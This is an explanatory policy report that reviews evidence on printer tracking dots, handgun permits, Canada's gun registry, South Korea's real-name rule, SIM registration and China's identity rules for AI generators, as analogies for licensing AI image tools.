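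The FBI's affidavit describes other evidence and does not mention the dots. A reporter had shown the NSA a copy of the report, and creases in it suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner's work computer showed email contact with The Intercept. The FBI arrested her two days before The Intercept published the report, so the dots in the published version cannot have led to her arrest. The NSA could have checked the dots on the copy it received, but its logs appear to have been enough. The dots would matter more to a source whose employer kept no such logs, and a news organisation that publishes a scan may reveal them to everyone.

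The Dresden researchers released software that masks the dots, partly to protect whistleblowers, but counterfeiters can use it too. As with many tracing systems, people who know about the dots and take the trouble to avoid them are the most likely to escape.

Many people overlook the tracking dots, as whoever forged some Pokémon cards apparently did twenty years after newspapers first reported the dots. In 2025 collectors examined cards that sellers had presented as prototypes from 1995 and 1996, and that CGC, a professional grading company, had certified as authentic. The dots on many of them gave a printing date in 2024. That date was enough to expose the forgeries without a serial number, a sales record or help from the police. CGC asked owners to return the cards for investigation.

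## Handgun permits and firearm registries

In some American states, someone who wants a handgun must first get a permit, usually from the police. These permits are the most similar to a user licence of any policy whose effect on serious crime researchers have tried to measure. Most of the evidence comes from Connecticut, which introduced a permit in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed one in 2007. Canada went further by making owners register every rifle and shotgun, but dropped the requirement in 2012.

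### Permits, background checks and registers

People debating gun control often treat three policies as one. Under a permit law, the buyer applies to a public authority for a permit before going to a seller. With a background check at the point of sale, the seller uses a government database to find out whether the law bars the buyer from owning a gun. A registry records who owns each gun.

Handgun permits work mainly before a crime, by screening and training buyers. *Gun Violence in Black and White* (Williams, 2021) reports that in Missouri the local sheriff's office vetted each applicant and could use arrest records and civil proceedings that the federal check does not include. Buyers needed the permit for private sales as well as shop purchases. HuffPost's *Connecticut Gun Control Law Sharply Reduced Gun-Related Violence, Report Says* explains that Connecticut made people apply to the police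 in person, raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21 and required safety training.

The federal background check is much less demanding. A dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI by phone or computer and normally gets an answer within minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the dealer can complete the sale. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* reports that federal law does not regulate sales between private individuals, although 21 states and the District of Columbia have extended the check to most private handgun sales. Researchers call this extended check a comprehensive or universal background check.

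After a crime, the most useful record links the gun to a person. Federal law forbids a central register of ordinary gun owners, so the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) must follow the serial number from the manufacturer to the dealer, whose paperwork names the first buyer. Investigators trace printers in a similar way, and both searches can fail when the first buyer has sold the item. A register that owners update after each sale would identify the current owner. Police could also use it to find out which guns to collect from someone a court has just barred from having them. But a register does not stop anyone from buying a gun. A permit system helps with tracing only if the authority also records what people buy with their permits.

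### Estimating what one state's law did

Nobody can observe what would have happened in Connecticut without its permit law. Comparing the state with a neighbour is risky, because the two may have been on different paths already. The synthetic control method instead builds an artificial comparison state from a weighted average of real ones. A computer chooses the weights so that the average follows Connecticut's homicide rate as closely as possible in the years before the law. The estimated effect in a later year t is:

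effect = Y(Connecticut, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t)

Y is the homicide rate and w(j) is the weight on comparison state j. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best match puts a weight of 0.7 on a state with 3 gun homicides per 100,000 people and 0.3 on a state with 5. The artificial state then has a rate of 3.6. If the real state has a rate of 2.7, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.9, or 25%.

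Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* that such a gap can be attributed to the law only if the match was good over a long period and no other gun policy changed. To see whether chance could explain the gap, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison state as if it had passed the law. If many of these states show gaps of the same size, the original gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect. The original Connecticut study had 39 possible comparison states. Even if Connecticut had the largest gap, a state picked at random from the 40 would have a 1 in 40 chance of ranking first, so the test could not put the probability of a chance result below 2.5%.

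### Connecticut and Missouri

Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, estimated that the state's gun homicide rate was 40% lower over the law's first ten years than it would otherwise have been. They found no comparable fall in killings by other means, as one would expect if the permit was responsible. They based the estimate on a comparison with a mixture of Rhode Island, New Hampshire, Nevada, Maryland and California, and it amounts to 296 fewer deaths, according to Governing. Those figures imply roughly 44 gun homicides a year with the law and 74 without it.

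*Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, accused the study's researchers of having "cherry-picked years" and searched for variables that gave the answer they wanted. *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, extended the data to 2017, and the estimated reduction shrank to 28%. The choice of period therefore affected the estimate, but a sizeable effect remained.

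The choice of comparison states is harder to settle. Rhode Island has only about a million people, so a few extra killings there raise its rate noticeably. Anything that made Rhode Island more violent after 1995 would have made Connecticut's law look more effective. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that a simpler comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, without the weights, showed a smaller reduction.

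Missouri, by contrast, repealed its permit requirement for handgun buyers. If permits reduce gun homicide, ending them should increase it. In *Effects of the repeal of Missouri's handgun purchaser licensing law on homicides* (2014), Webster, Crifasi and Vernick compared Missouri with other states. After adjusting for unemployment, poverty, policing and other factors, they found that gun homicide rose by about a quarter after the repeal. McCourt and colleagues, using synthetic control and later data, estimated the rise at 47%.

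Part of that larger figure may be unrelated to permits. McCourt and colleagues also found an 18% rise in homicides without guns, which a handgun law should not have caused. Missouri seems to have become more violent for other reasons too. The police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson in 2014 led to months of unrest, and murders in nearby St Louis rose sharply around then. Williams mentions that a 2005 law letting people carry guns openly in vehicles may also have contributed, as may cuts to the police in St Louis and Kansas City after the 2008 recession.

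Williams focused on those two cities, which had accounted for nearly 80% of the state's gun violence, and used 26 years of data from before the repeal. Gun homicides of Black residents rose by 19%. Killings of Black residents by other means fell by 22%, the opposite of the statewide result. Williams attributes the fall to people switching to guns, mainly in killings of victims aged 15 to 24. The average change for White residents was not significant.

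| Study | Change in the law | Data | Gun homicide | Other homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | 1984–2005 | −40% | No clear fall |
| McCourt and colleagues | Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | 1985–2017 | −28% | Not given here |
| McCourt and colleagues | Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | 1985–2017 | +47% | +18% |
| Williams | Missouri repeals permits, 2007; Black residents of two cities | 1981–2018 | +19% | −22% |

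Williams's figures give a rare estimate of displacement between weapons. Repealing the permit law added 13.2 gun deaths a year per 100,000 Black residents and removed 3.8 deaths by other means. This implies that the law had been preventing 13.2 gun deaths while adding 3.8 killings by other means. In the displacement formula, m would be about 0.28, so more than 70% of the benefit remained. One reason is that a knife is a poor substitute for a gun, whereas an image generator without a licence requirement could be a very good substitute for one that has it.

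A more recent study, *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide*, found that gun killings by partners rose by 27.6% after Missouri's repeal, again among Black victims and not White ones. McCourt and colleagues estimated that gun suicides fell by between 23% and 41% in Connecticut and rose by 23.5% in Missouri, the same direction as gun homicides in each state. However, in a separate study of suicide, Crifasi, one of McCourt's co-authors, and others applied a second statistical method, which confirmed the fall in Connecticut but not the rise in Missouri.

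These studies are not fully independent, because they examine the same two states and often share authors. Degli Esposti and colleagues found 17 studies that used synthetic control on gun laws, and one academic had co-written seven of them. They still call the evidence for permits "compelling", because deaths fell when a permit law took effect and rose when one ended. Coincidence is less likely to explain both changes than either one alone.

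*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* looked at many more states and also found lower gun homicide where the law required permits. Its main weakness is that states with low or falling homicide may be the most likely to pass such laws, in which case low homicide would help explain the laws rather than result from them. This objection applies less to Missouri's repeal, because the state had had its law for 86 years.

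### Why permits may do more than background checks

McCourt and colleagues also studied Maryland and Pennsylvania, which extended background checks to more handgun sales in the 1990s without requiring a permit at the time. They found no consistent change in deaths. Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states*. Gun suicides fell in Oregon, but the result depended on the statistical model, and they could not find a good comparison for Delaware. Counting earlier work on Indiana, California and Tennessee, they concluded that extending checks to private sales, at least as states now do it, is not enough by itself to reduce a state's gun deaths significantly.

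Many people seem to have ignored the extended checks. When Washington introduced its version, opponents held an "I will not comply" rally in the state capital, and county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce their state's law. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that the number of background checks rose in Delaware and Oregon after such laws but not in Washington or Colorado. A law that doesn't increase checks is unlikely to reduce deaths. Private sellers have little reason to insist on a check that takes time when nobody will notice if they skip it.

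A buyer who applies for a permit in person must face an officer, hand over documents and wait, which may deter someone who wants a gun for a crime. The studies can't isolate the effect of this step because other rules changed at the same time. Connecticut introduced a higher age limit and a training course along with the permit, and Missouri's repeal ended both the sheriff's vetting and the screening of private sales. It is reasonable to think that applying in person matters, but nobody has compared an in-person application with an otherwise identical online one.

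RAND, a research organisation that spent ten years reviewing American gun studies, draws more cautious conclusions than the permit studies do. Its last scheduled review covers 207 studies and reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce homicide (RAND, 2026). RAND grades evidence of an effect as limited, moderate or supportive. In 2024 it had found limited evidence that permits may reduce mass shootings (The Trace, 2024). In the 2026 edition, RAND gave its top grade to the evidence that safe-storage laws reduce gun suicides and gun homicides among children and adolescents, according to We Are The Mighty, a news site about the military.

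RAND's caution does not necessarily conflict with the large effects that McCourt and colleagues estimated. RAND grades how much good evidence exists, not how large an effect is, and very few states have adopted or dropped a permit requirement in the period with good data. More research may not settle the question soon. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* notes that there are only 50 states to compare and that gun homicides are statistically rare.

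Permits also deter lawful buyers. Williams found that federal background checks for handguns in Missouri roughly doubled after the repeal, an increase of 1,387 a year per 100,000 residents. If checks are a fair guide to sales, the permit had deterred many purchases, and the vast majority of those buyers would never have shot anyone. Supporters of gun control may see fewer guns as a benefit in itself, but few people would say the same about fewer illustrators or dubbing studios using AI.

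### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada had registered handguns since 1934. The Firearms Act of 1995 extended registration to rifles and shotguns and required every gun owner to hold a licence. The government wanted police to be able to trace a gun to its owner and to know whether there were guns in a house before entering it. It also expected owners to store guns more carefully, and to be more cautious about passing them on, if the guns were registered in their names.

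The cost became a scandal. The Canadian government had forecast spending of C$119 million, with fees covering all but C$2 million. In December 2002 the auditor general reported that the programme would cost about C$1 billion by 2005 and collect around C$140 million in fees, making the net cost more than 400 times the forecast. The C$1 billion includes licensing owners as well as registering guns, a fact that critics of the register often leave out.

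Owners eventually registered about seven million long guns. Nobody knew how many existed, so the compliance rate is uncertain. Several provinces said they would not prosecute people who failed to register. From 2006 the federal government, which by then opposed the register, offered an amnesty that it kept renewing. As with CB radio, complying took time and money, and most people who ignored the requirement faced no penalty.

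In *Canadian Firearms Legislation and Effects on Homicide 1974 to 2008* (2012), Caillin Langmann, an emergency doctor, applied several statistical methods to national figures to test whether homicide changed after each of three gun laws, including the 1995 law. None of the laws was followed by a significant fall in homicide beyond the existing trend. Unemployment, the age of the population and other social factors explained the figures better. However, Blais, Gagné and Linteau analysed the provinces separately from 1974 to 2004 and concluded, in a Canadian criminology journal in 2011, that the 1995 law had reduced killings with long guns.

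Canada's gun homicide rate was already falling before its 1995 firearms law, so estimates of the law's effect depend heavily on how far researchers assume the rate would have fallen anyway. The law also took effect in stages over about seven years, which leaves no obvious date for a before-and-after comparison. Because Canada introduced licences, storage rules and the register as parts of one programme, even a clear drop would not show that the register had caused it.

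A more direct measure is how often the register contained the gun used in a killing. Gary Mauser, an academic and prominent critic of the register, counted 1,485 gun homicides in Canada between 2003 and 2010. Police knew the gun was registered to the accused in 73 of them, or about 5%. The true share must be somewhat higher, since police never recover many of the guns. But the figure suggests that a search of the register could rarely have led detectives to the killer.

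Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun register in April 2012 and ordered the destruction of its records. Quebec sued to keep the data on its own residents, lost in the Supreme Court in 2015, and later built its own register. Canada still licenses gun owners and registers handguns, but the national government no longer registers most guns.

### Ways round a permit

The simplest way to evade a background check is to have someone with a clean record, called a straw purchaser, buy the gun. In most states nobody has to check or record a private transfer, so handing the gun over "bears little risk or cost to the straw purchaser", according to the researchers quoted in Gov1's *Study*. The straw purchaser can claim to have lost the gun or sold it to a stranger. In *Firearm transactions and background checks in Missouri, USA in 2020*, Weigend Vargas, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated from 361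 survey responses that 44% of Missouri gun transactions in 2020 involved no background check.

A permit requirement makes it less comfortable to buy a gun for someone else, because the straw purchaser has to apply to the police in person. Webster (2022), who worked on several of the permit studies, describes the deterrence of illegal transfers as a key mechanism in his slides. Police can often recognise a straw purchase by how soon the gun turns up at a crime scene. The number of guns found at crime scenes within a year of sale doubled in Missouri after the permit law was repealed, and fell by 76% in Maryland after the state adopted a licence in 2013. In Baltimore, 40% of surveyed people on parole or probation said the Maryland law had made it harder to get a gun. These figures are consistent with permits hindering straw purchasers, but the other 60% of those surveyed, who belonged to a group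 the law was aimed at, did not report any extra difficulty.

People who can't buy a gun legally have other sources. In a 2016 federal survey of American prisoners, about 43% of those who had a gun during their offence said they got it on the street or from the underground market, and another 25% from a relative or friend. Only 6% had stolen it themselves, though some of the guns sold on the street were presumably stolen earlier. About 7% had bought one from a licensed dealer under their own name, so dealer background checks reach few of these offenders directly. A permit law can still affect the rest if it reduces the number of guns that pass from legal buyers into the underground market.

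*Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* reports that guns used in crimes in states with strict gun laws often come from states with looser ones, especially nearby. The study also found that a permit requirement in one state was associated with fewer gun deaths in the states around it. It could not show cause and effect, but if the link is causal, a permit law has some benefit for people outside the state that passes it.

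People can avoid gun shops altogether by making guns at home. Federal law treats the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, as the firearm. Companies began selling kits in which this part was slightly unfinished, and argued that the kits were therefore not firearms and needed neither a serial number nor a background check. One person built a working gun in 21 minutes from a kit they had never seen before. Police sent ATF about 1,600 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023. Some of the increase probably reflects police learning to recognise and report these guns, but it is too steep for that to be the only cause. ATF can almost never trace them to a buyer.

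In 2022 ATF issued a rule that made sellers of the most easily finished gun kits get a dealer's licence, put serial numbers on the parts and run background checks. Manufacturers and gun owners sued, but in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, holding that the law on firearms covers at least some of these kits. The decision did not settle whether the law covers kits that take more work to finish, and it did not address the unmarked guns people already owned or those they make with 3D printers from online files. A downloaded image generator is the nearest AI equivalent of a home-made gun, and it takes less skill to obtain.

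### From handguns to generators

The gun studies suggest that how people apply for a licence may matter more than whether their names are kept in a registry. This is a problem for AI licensing because the cheapest checks happen online and take minutes, much like the federal check at a gun shop. An interview at a police station would be closer to what Connecticut required, but it would be a heavy burden for someone who wants to make a birthday card. A government would therefore probably have to limit the interview requirement to a small class of tools, such as realistic voice cloning.

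Straw purchasing would be easy with AI accounts. A student could use an older brother's login, and a fraud gang could pay someone to open an account. But the registered owner would be more exposed than a straw purchaser of guns, who loses control of the gun after passing it on and can plausibly deny knowing what happened next. If the service can trace a deepfake to an account, investigators will come to its registered owner first. Stolen accounts would weaken this deterrent, because the registered owner would then be another victim.

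Canada's experience with its firearm registry applies quite directly to schemes that depend on tracing. If most sexual deepfakes came from unregistered tools, a register of everyone else would help investigators about as little as Canada's helped homicide detectives, even if it were complete and accurate.

The estimates of lives saved do not carry over to AI generators, because guns are physical objects. Each armed robber needs a gun, and each gun has to be manufactured, transported and sold. Most illegal guns were first sold legally, so tighter control of legal buyers can gradually make guns scarcer and more expensive on the illegal market. Once one person releases an open-weight model, everyone else can have an identical copy. Seizing a computer also achieves less than seizing a gun, because the owner can download the same model onto another computer.

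## Real-name rules for websites, phones and AI services

A government that licensed the millions of people who use AI generators would probably have them enter an identity number or confirm a phone number, which takes a few minutes, rather than go to a police station, as handgun buyers do in Connecticut. From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required this kind of check for people who posted on large websites. More than 150 governments require one for people who buy SIM cards, and China requires one for users of AI generators.

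### How South Korea's rule worked

South Korea introduced identity checks gradually. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* reports that in 2003 the government asked four big web portals to develop real-name systems, and that a 2004 change to election law required people to verify their identity before posting on election-related sites. Support for a wider rule grew after internet mobs attacked several private individuals. In the best-known case, a woman on the subway refused to clean up after her dog, and within days internet users had published her photograph and identified her.

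The wider rule took effect in July 2007. Its details appear in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the 2012 ruling that ended the rule. At first it covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. Only 35 sites met these thresholds. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site, which raised the number covered to 153. The rule also applied to the websites of 1,150 public agencies, according to The Korea Times (2007). It left out blogs, members-only sites and social networks because the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), regarded them as private.

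To post a message, a user had to enter a resident registration number (a 13-digit code that indicates the holder's birth date, sex and place of registration) or a substitute number for online use, according to The Korea Times' *More Limits Planned on Internet Anonymity* (2008). The site usually passed the details to a credit-rating agency, which checked them against its own records. The law also allowed checks by fax or in person, but hardly any site used them. The agency could confirm that a name and number matched, but not that they belonged to the user.

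Users who passed the identity check could still post under a nickname. The site kept their verified identity until six months after the post came down, and police could request it. This resembled an escrowed identity, except that dozens of private companies held the records and no judge had to approve each request. A site that ignored an order to check its users could be fined up to 30 million won, or about $30,000.

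### Did comments become less abusive?

In the month the rule started, an official at the information ministry told The Korea Times that a trial on the big portals had sharply reduced nasty posts. But a spokesman for Daum, one of those portals, said its staff were still struggling to delete such posts.

Critics of the rule often quote a fall in malicious comments from 13.9% to 13.0%. The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective* attributes the numbers to the KCC and dates them to 2007 and 2008. Poynter (2012) reports only that malicious comments decreased by 0.9%, which is misleading because the drop was 0.9 percentage points, a relative decline of about 6%.

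The dates are a bigger problem, because the ministry published its first survey in October 2007, when the rule was already in force. Korean accounts of that survey usually put the malicious share at 15.8% before the rule and 13.9% after it. If they are right, the often-quoted fall compares two moments after the rule began and leaves out an earlier drop of 1.9 points. The total fall would then be 2.8 points, or nearly a fifth. In its ruling, the Constitutional Court gave none of these percentages and said only that the KCC's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory and insulting posts. The often-quoted fall is therefore poor evidence that the rule failed, but so are the official surveys as evidence that it worked, because they did not compare the covered sites with anything else.

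Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), compared the periods before and after the rule with the same months of 2006, when there was no such rule. They collected about two million posts from the political forum of a leading portal, where people used nicknames, and a smaller number from a newspaper forum that had always displayed real names. They searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions.

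On the portal, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the 2007 rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after. In the same part of 2006, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. Subtracting the 2006 change gives an estimated effect of about −2.2 percentage points. On the newspaper forum, where everyone could already see who was posting, swearing hardly changed.

Most of the reduction on the portal came from its busiest users:

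| Posts per user per month | Posts with swear words per month, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 277 | 243 | −12% |
| 3 to 10 | 312 | 229 | −27% |
| 11 or more | 434 | 246 | −43% |
| All users | 1,022 | 717 | −30% |

About a tenth of the reduction in the last row came from people posting less. The rest is consistent with deterrence, since people who post every day have more to lose if the site or the police act against them. People who posted once or twice a month still swore in a far larger share of their messages than regular posters did.

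It is less clear whether individuals changed their behaviour. Cho and Kim found that, of 199 people who had sworn on the portal in the month before the rule, about 32% swore again in the month after it. Of 378 people who had sworn in July 2006, 30% swore again the following month. The total may therefore have fallen because different people were posting, rather than because the same people became more polite.

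Cho and Kim also calculated that, after the rule, people who had posted only once became less likely to swear again and the heaviest users became more likely to. This seems to contradict the table, but the calculation compares each group in 2007 with the average for all users in 2006. People who post more often have more chances to swear again, so the same pattern could appear even if the rule had no effect.

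The longer-term result is also ambiguous. Over six months, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.58% to 3.26%, but the number of such posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month because the forum grew so much. South Korea elected a president that December, and the campaign probably attracted people who did not normally use the forum. For someone being insulted, the number of insults matters more than their share of all posts.

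Most large Korean sites already checked identity numbers at sign-up before 2007, and existing members did not have to do anything when the rule began. The rule therefore barely changed many users' actual chance of being identified. It may have made them more aware of that chance, which would raise p in the deterrence model. Because most large sites already had identity checks, the Korean rule is a weak test of what happens when a government introduces them to a service that has never had them.

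Other studies found smaller effects on abuse and larger ones on participation. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Real Name System on Internet Bulletin Boards* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) found that slander and swearing declined in replies but not in the posts that started a discussion, and that fewer people took part. Its data covered only ten days on each side of the change. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* (Lyou) found that comments on Daum fell clearly in the short term and seemed to keep declining, but Cho and Kim saw no lasting loss of participation. Together, the studies suggest that the rule removed some abuse, perhaps a fifth to a third on some forums for a few months, but also discouraged some harmless comments.

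### Ways round the Korean rule

Some Koreans moved to foreign websites, which the rule did not reach. Han and Kim's study of how people avoided the rule, *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택* (2011), describes a wave of "cyber asylum" after the street protests of 2008, when users who feared prosecution for criticising the government left Korean email services and forums. Han and Kim judge that few people left, mostly committed political writers. Moving to a foreign site meant getting used to an unfamiliar design and a new language, and losing a reputation built up over years. Users of image generators have much weaker ties to any one tool, because they leave no audience behind when they switch.

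Google refused to check the identities of YouTube's Korean users. Instead, in 2009, it turned off uploads and comments for accounts set to South Korea, according to ETNews. Users could restore both by choosing another country in the settings.

Website owners also found a way to avoid the rule. In April 2010 the technology news site Bloter closed its comment section when the KCC put it on the list of covered sites. Three months later it began displaying comments that readers had written on Facebook and other social networks, which were exempt. By March 2011 about 110 news sites, public bodies and politicians were doing the same. The KCC decided not to apply the rule to them, partly because it could not make foreign networks check Korean users' identities. The number of covered sites fell from 167 in 2010 to 146 in 2011, which Han and Kim attribute to these comment systems.

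Han and Kim also surveyed 683 people who read or wrote about politics online. The most active were the most likely to oppose the rule, and users who thought portals had become more restrictive were more willing to censor themselves or go elsewhere. The survey measured intentions rather than actions, but a few people write a large share of political comments, so losing even a small number of them could noticeably change a forum.

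### The data breach and the court ruling

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the South Korean portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, a number equal to about 70% of the country's population. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) lists names, mobile numbers and email addresses among the stolen data. In August the government said it would drop the real-name rule, and in December the Korea Communications Commission (KCC) announced a review, according to The Korea Times (2011).

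The rule was only partly to blame, since Korean sites had been collecting identity numbers for their own purposes before 2007. But it prohibited them from reducing the risk by collecting less or deleting their users' identities.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down on 23 August 2012. The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks could serve it. They also rejected the argument that the rule was prior censorship, because officials did not read posts before publication. But they found that the rule did too much harm for what it achieved.

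The court thought less restrictive measures could achieve the same goal. Police could trace most offenders through internet addresses, and anyone able to avoid this by using another person's computer could also get past the identity check by using another person's number. Sites could also take down illegal posts, and victims could sue. The court also objected to the storage period, which began only when a post was removed, so a site might have to keep the author's identity indefinitely if nobody deleted the post.

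The judges then weighed the benefits against the costs. They found no evidence of a significant fall in defamation, and noted that users were escaping to foreign sites and social networks. The costs were that people unsure of what the law prohibited might stay silent, and that foreigners without a resident number could not post at all. In the legal commentary *제한적 본인확인제 위헌 결정과 인터넷윤리 법제에서의 시사점*, Hwang (2013) considers the missing data on defamation one of the decisive reasons for the ruling. The government had run surveys for years but could not prove that the rule worked.

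Using an image generator is not the same as publishing an opinion, so a court might treat a licence to use a generator more leniently than a real-name rule for posting online. The Korean judges have distinguished between types of site. In January 2021 they struck down the real-name rule for election periods (*Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021). But in December 2022 they voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

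### Compulsory registration of phone cards

Many online services now treat a phone number as proof of identity. That proof is only as reliable as the phone company's record of who owns the SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to a network. Governments have usually justified compulsory SIM registration as a way to fight kidnapping, terrorism or fraud.

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, reviewed phone registration laws in 2013 and again in 2016. It found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime, and reported that Britain and the Czech Republic, among others, had considered and rejected such a requirement. Operators pay for most of the checks and lose customers who fail them, so the GSMA has an interest in reaching this conclusion. Its finding also reflects a shortage of good studies. Most countries registered everyone within a year or two, so researchers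 have no unregistered region for comparison.

Mexico started a national register of mobile users in 2009, mainly to stop kidnappers and extortionists from using anonymous phones. Owners could register by text message, and nobody checked that the details belonged to the sender. Newspapers reported that people had registered phones in the name of the president, Felipe Calderón. In 2010 copies of official databases, reportedly including the phone register, were on sale at a street market in Mexico City. Reports of extortion by phone rose by about 40% between 2009 and 2010. Mexico was in the middle of a drug war, so the increase does not show that registration encouraged extortion, but the government had no fall in extortion to cite as evidence that the register worked. Congress voted to abolish the register, and the repeal took effect in 2012.

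Mexico's Congress tried again in 2021 with a register that would have included biometric data such as fingerprints. The Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022 as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. Under a third scheme, which began in January 2026, operators link each number to an official ID and the owner's population registry code, with no central biometric database. Existing customers had until 30 June 2026 to comply or lose service. Checking official documents fixes the weakest part of the 2009 scheme, but it does not stop someone from registering a SIM card and handing it to a gang.

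The Philippines passed its SIM registration law in October 2022, after a wave of scam texts that addressed people by name. Users registered online with a photo of an ID and a selfie, and by the final deadline in July 2023 they had registered about 114 million of the country's 168 million SIM cards. The operators disconnected the rest, many of which were probably spares or out of use. That September, the National Bureau of Investigation told senators that its agents had registered cards using an ID with a picture of a monkey. The operators had collected the images without checking them properly.

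Philippine officials said that complaints about scam texts fell sharply in the first months of registration, but fraud as a whole did not fall. Police in Metro Manila recorded about two and a half times as many cybercrimes in the first half of 2023 as a year earlier, though some of the rise may reflect better reporting. Scammers turned to messaging apps and to "text blasters", portable transmitters that imitate a phone mast and send messages to nearby phones. Text blasters do not need a SIM card, so registration cannot stop them. In the displacement formula, d may have been high for ordinary scam texts, but m was probably high too.

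### Cards and accounts in other people's names

When a check becomes stricter, criminals can pay someone else to pass it. Philippine police who raided scam centres found thousands of SIM cards that were already registered. Singapore has required ID for prepaid SIM cards since 2005, yet its police linked more than 23,000 local mobile lines to scams and other cybercrime in 2023, about four times as many as in 2021. In January 2025, Singapore made it an offence to give another person a SIM card while having reason to think it would be used for crime.

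A register still helps in such cases because it gives police the name of the person who sold the card. But the seller can say the card was lost, as a straw purchaser of guns can, and may know the buyer only as a username on a messaging app. If most sellers are poor or naive, prosecuting them punishes the people who were cheapest to recruit and leaves the organisers free to find more.

China has gone furthest in prosecuting people who lend their identities. Since December 2019, its phone operators have had to scan a customer's face before connecting a new number, and in October 2020 police began a national campaign against the trade in phone and bank cards. Prosecutors charged about 129,000 people in 2021 with assisting online crime, an offence that covers much of this trade. They described many of the accused as young, poorly educated and on low incomes. The 2022 law on telecom and online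 fraud then banned the sale, rental or lending of phone cards, bank accounts and internet accounts.

These prosecutions show how large a market in borrowed identities can become even where nearly every phone has a registered owner. The prosecutions probably also raised the price of those identities, which would deter a fraud gang less than a teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate.

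### China's identity rule for AI generators

China's rules on "deep synthesis" took effect on 10 January 2023. The term covers software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Article 9 requires providers to verify their users' real identities and forbids them to let unverified users publish through the service. Providers can check identity using a phone number, an ID card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service.

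Several other articles deal with misuse more directly. Article 10 requires providers to review what users enter and what the system produces. Article 14 requires providers of face or voice editing to remind users to tell the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, but the provider does not have to see the consent. Article 16 requires providers to store logs and to label content in a way that does not interfere with its use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the content could mislead the public, as with cloned voices and realistic faces.

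To pass a phone check, the user enters a mobile number and types in a code that arrives by text, which proves that the user has the phone at that moment. The AI company may learn only the number, while the phone operator holds the name. To identify whoever made a clip, police must connect the clip with an account, then get the phone number from the AI company and the registered owner's name from the operator. If the SIM card is rented, they reach the person who rented it out.

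With the state's online identity service, whose rules took effect in July 2025, users don't have to give the company a phone number or ID. They prove who they are to a government platform, which issues a code for use on other services. Private companies then hold less personal data, so a breach like the one at Nate and Cyworld would do less damage. But the government platform becomes a more tempting target for hackers, and the state can more easily connect one person's accounts.

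Labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 tie labels to identity. Providers must normally add a visible or audible label, such as a caption on a video or a spoken notice in a recording. They must also add metadata to the file that names the provider and gives the content a reference number. Social media platforms must check for this metadata and tell viewers when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

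Article 9 of the labelling rules lets a user ask for output without the visible label, which a film studio or advertising agency might want. The provider may agree if its contract with the user makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and if it keeps records, including who received the file, for at least six months. The hidden metadata stays in place, and a user who publishes the file must still declare it as AI-generated.

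This exception is one of the closest things in current law to a user licence for a specific capability. The user gives up some anonymity and accepts a duty, and in return gets a capability that the default service withholds. But the exception has no eligibility test, and six months is a short time to keep records. A sexual deepfake can surface a year after someone made it, when the provider may have already deleted the only record of who received it. South Korea's rule had the opposite problem of keeping records too long, since they could last as long as the post did.

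The rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They do not require identification from people who privately run downloaded models, including the open-weight video models that Chinese companies release.

### Enforcement and evidence of effect

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025. Its targets included apps that undress people in photographs and tools that clone faces or voices without consent. In June the CAC said the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and acted against 3,700 accounts. In February 2026 it reported acting against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabeled AI content.

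Most of the individual cases that officials have publicised began with a published post rather than a generator's records. In 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man surnamed Hong over a false story about a train crash. He had written it with ChatGPT, which does not officially serve China and had never checked his identity under Chinese rules, so the identity rule for generators did not help police find him. They found him through the accounts that had posted the story, with help from the older identity rule for publishing platforms.

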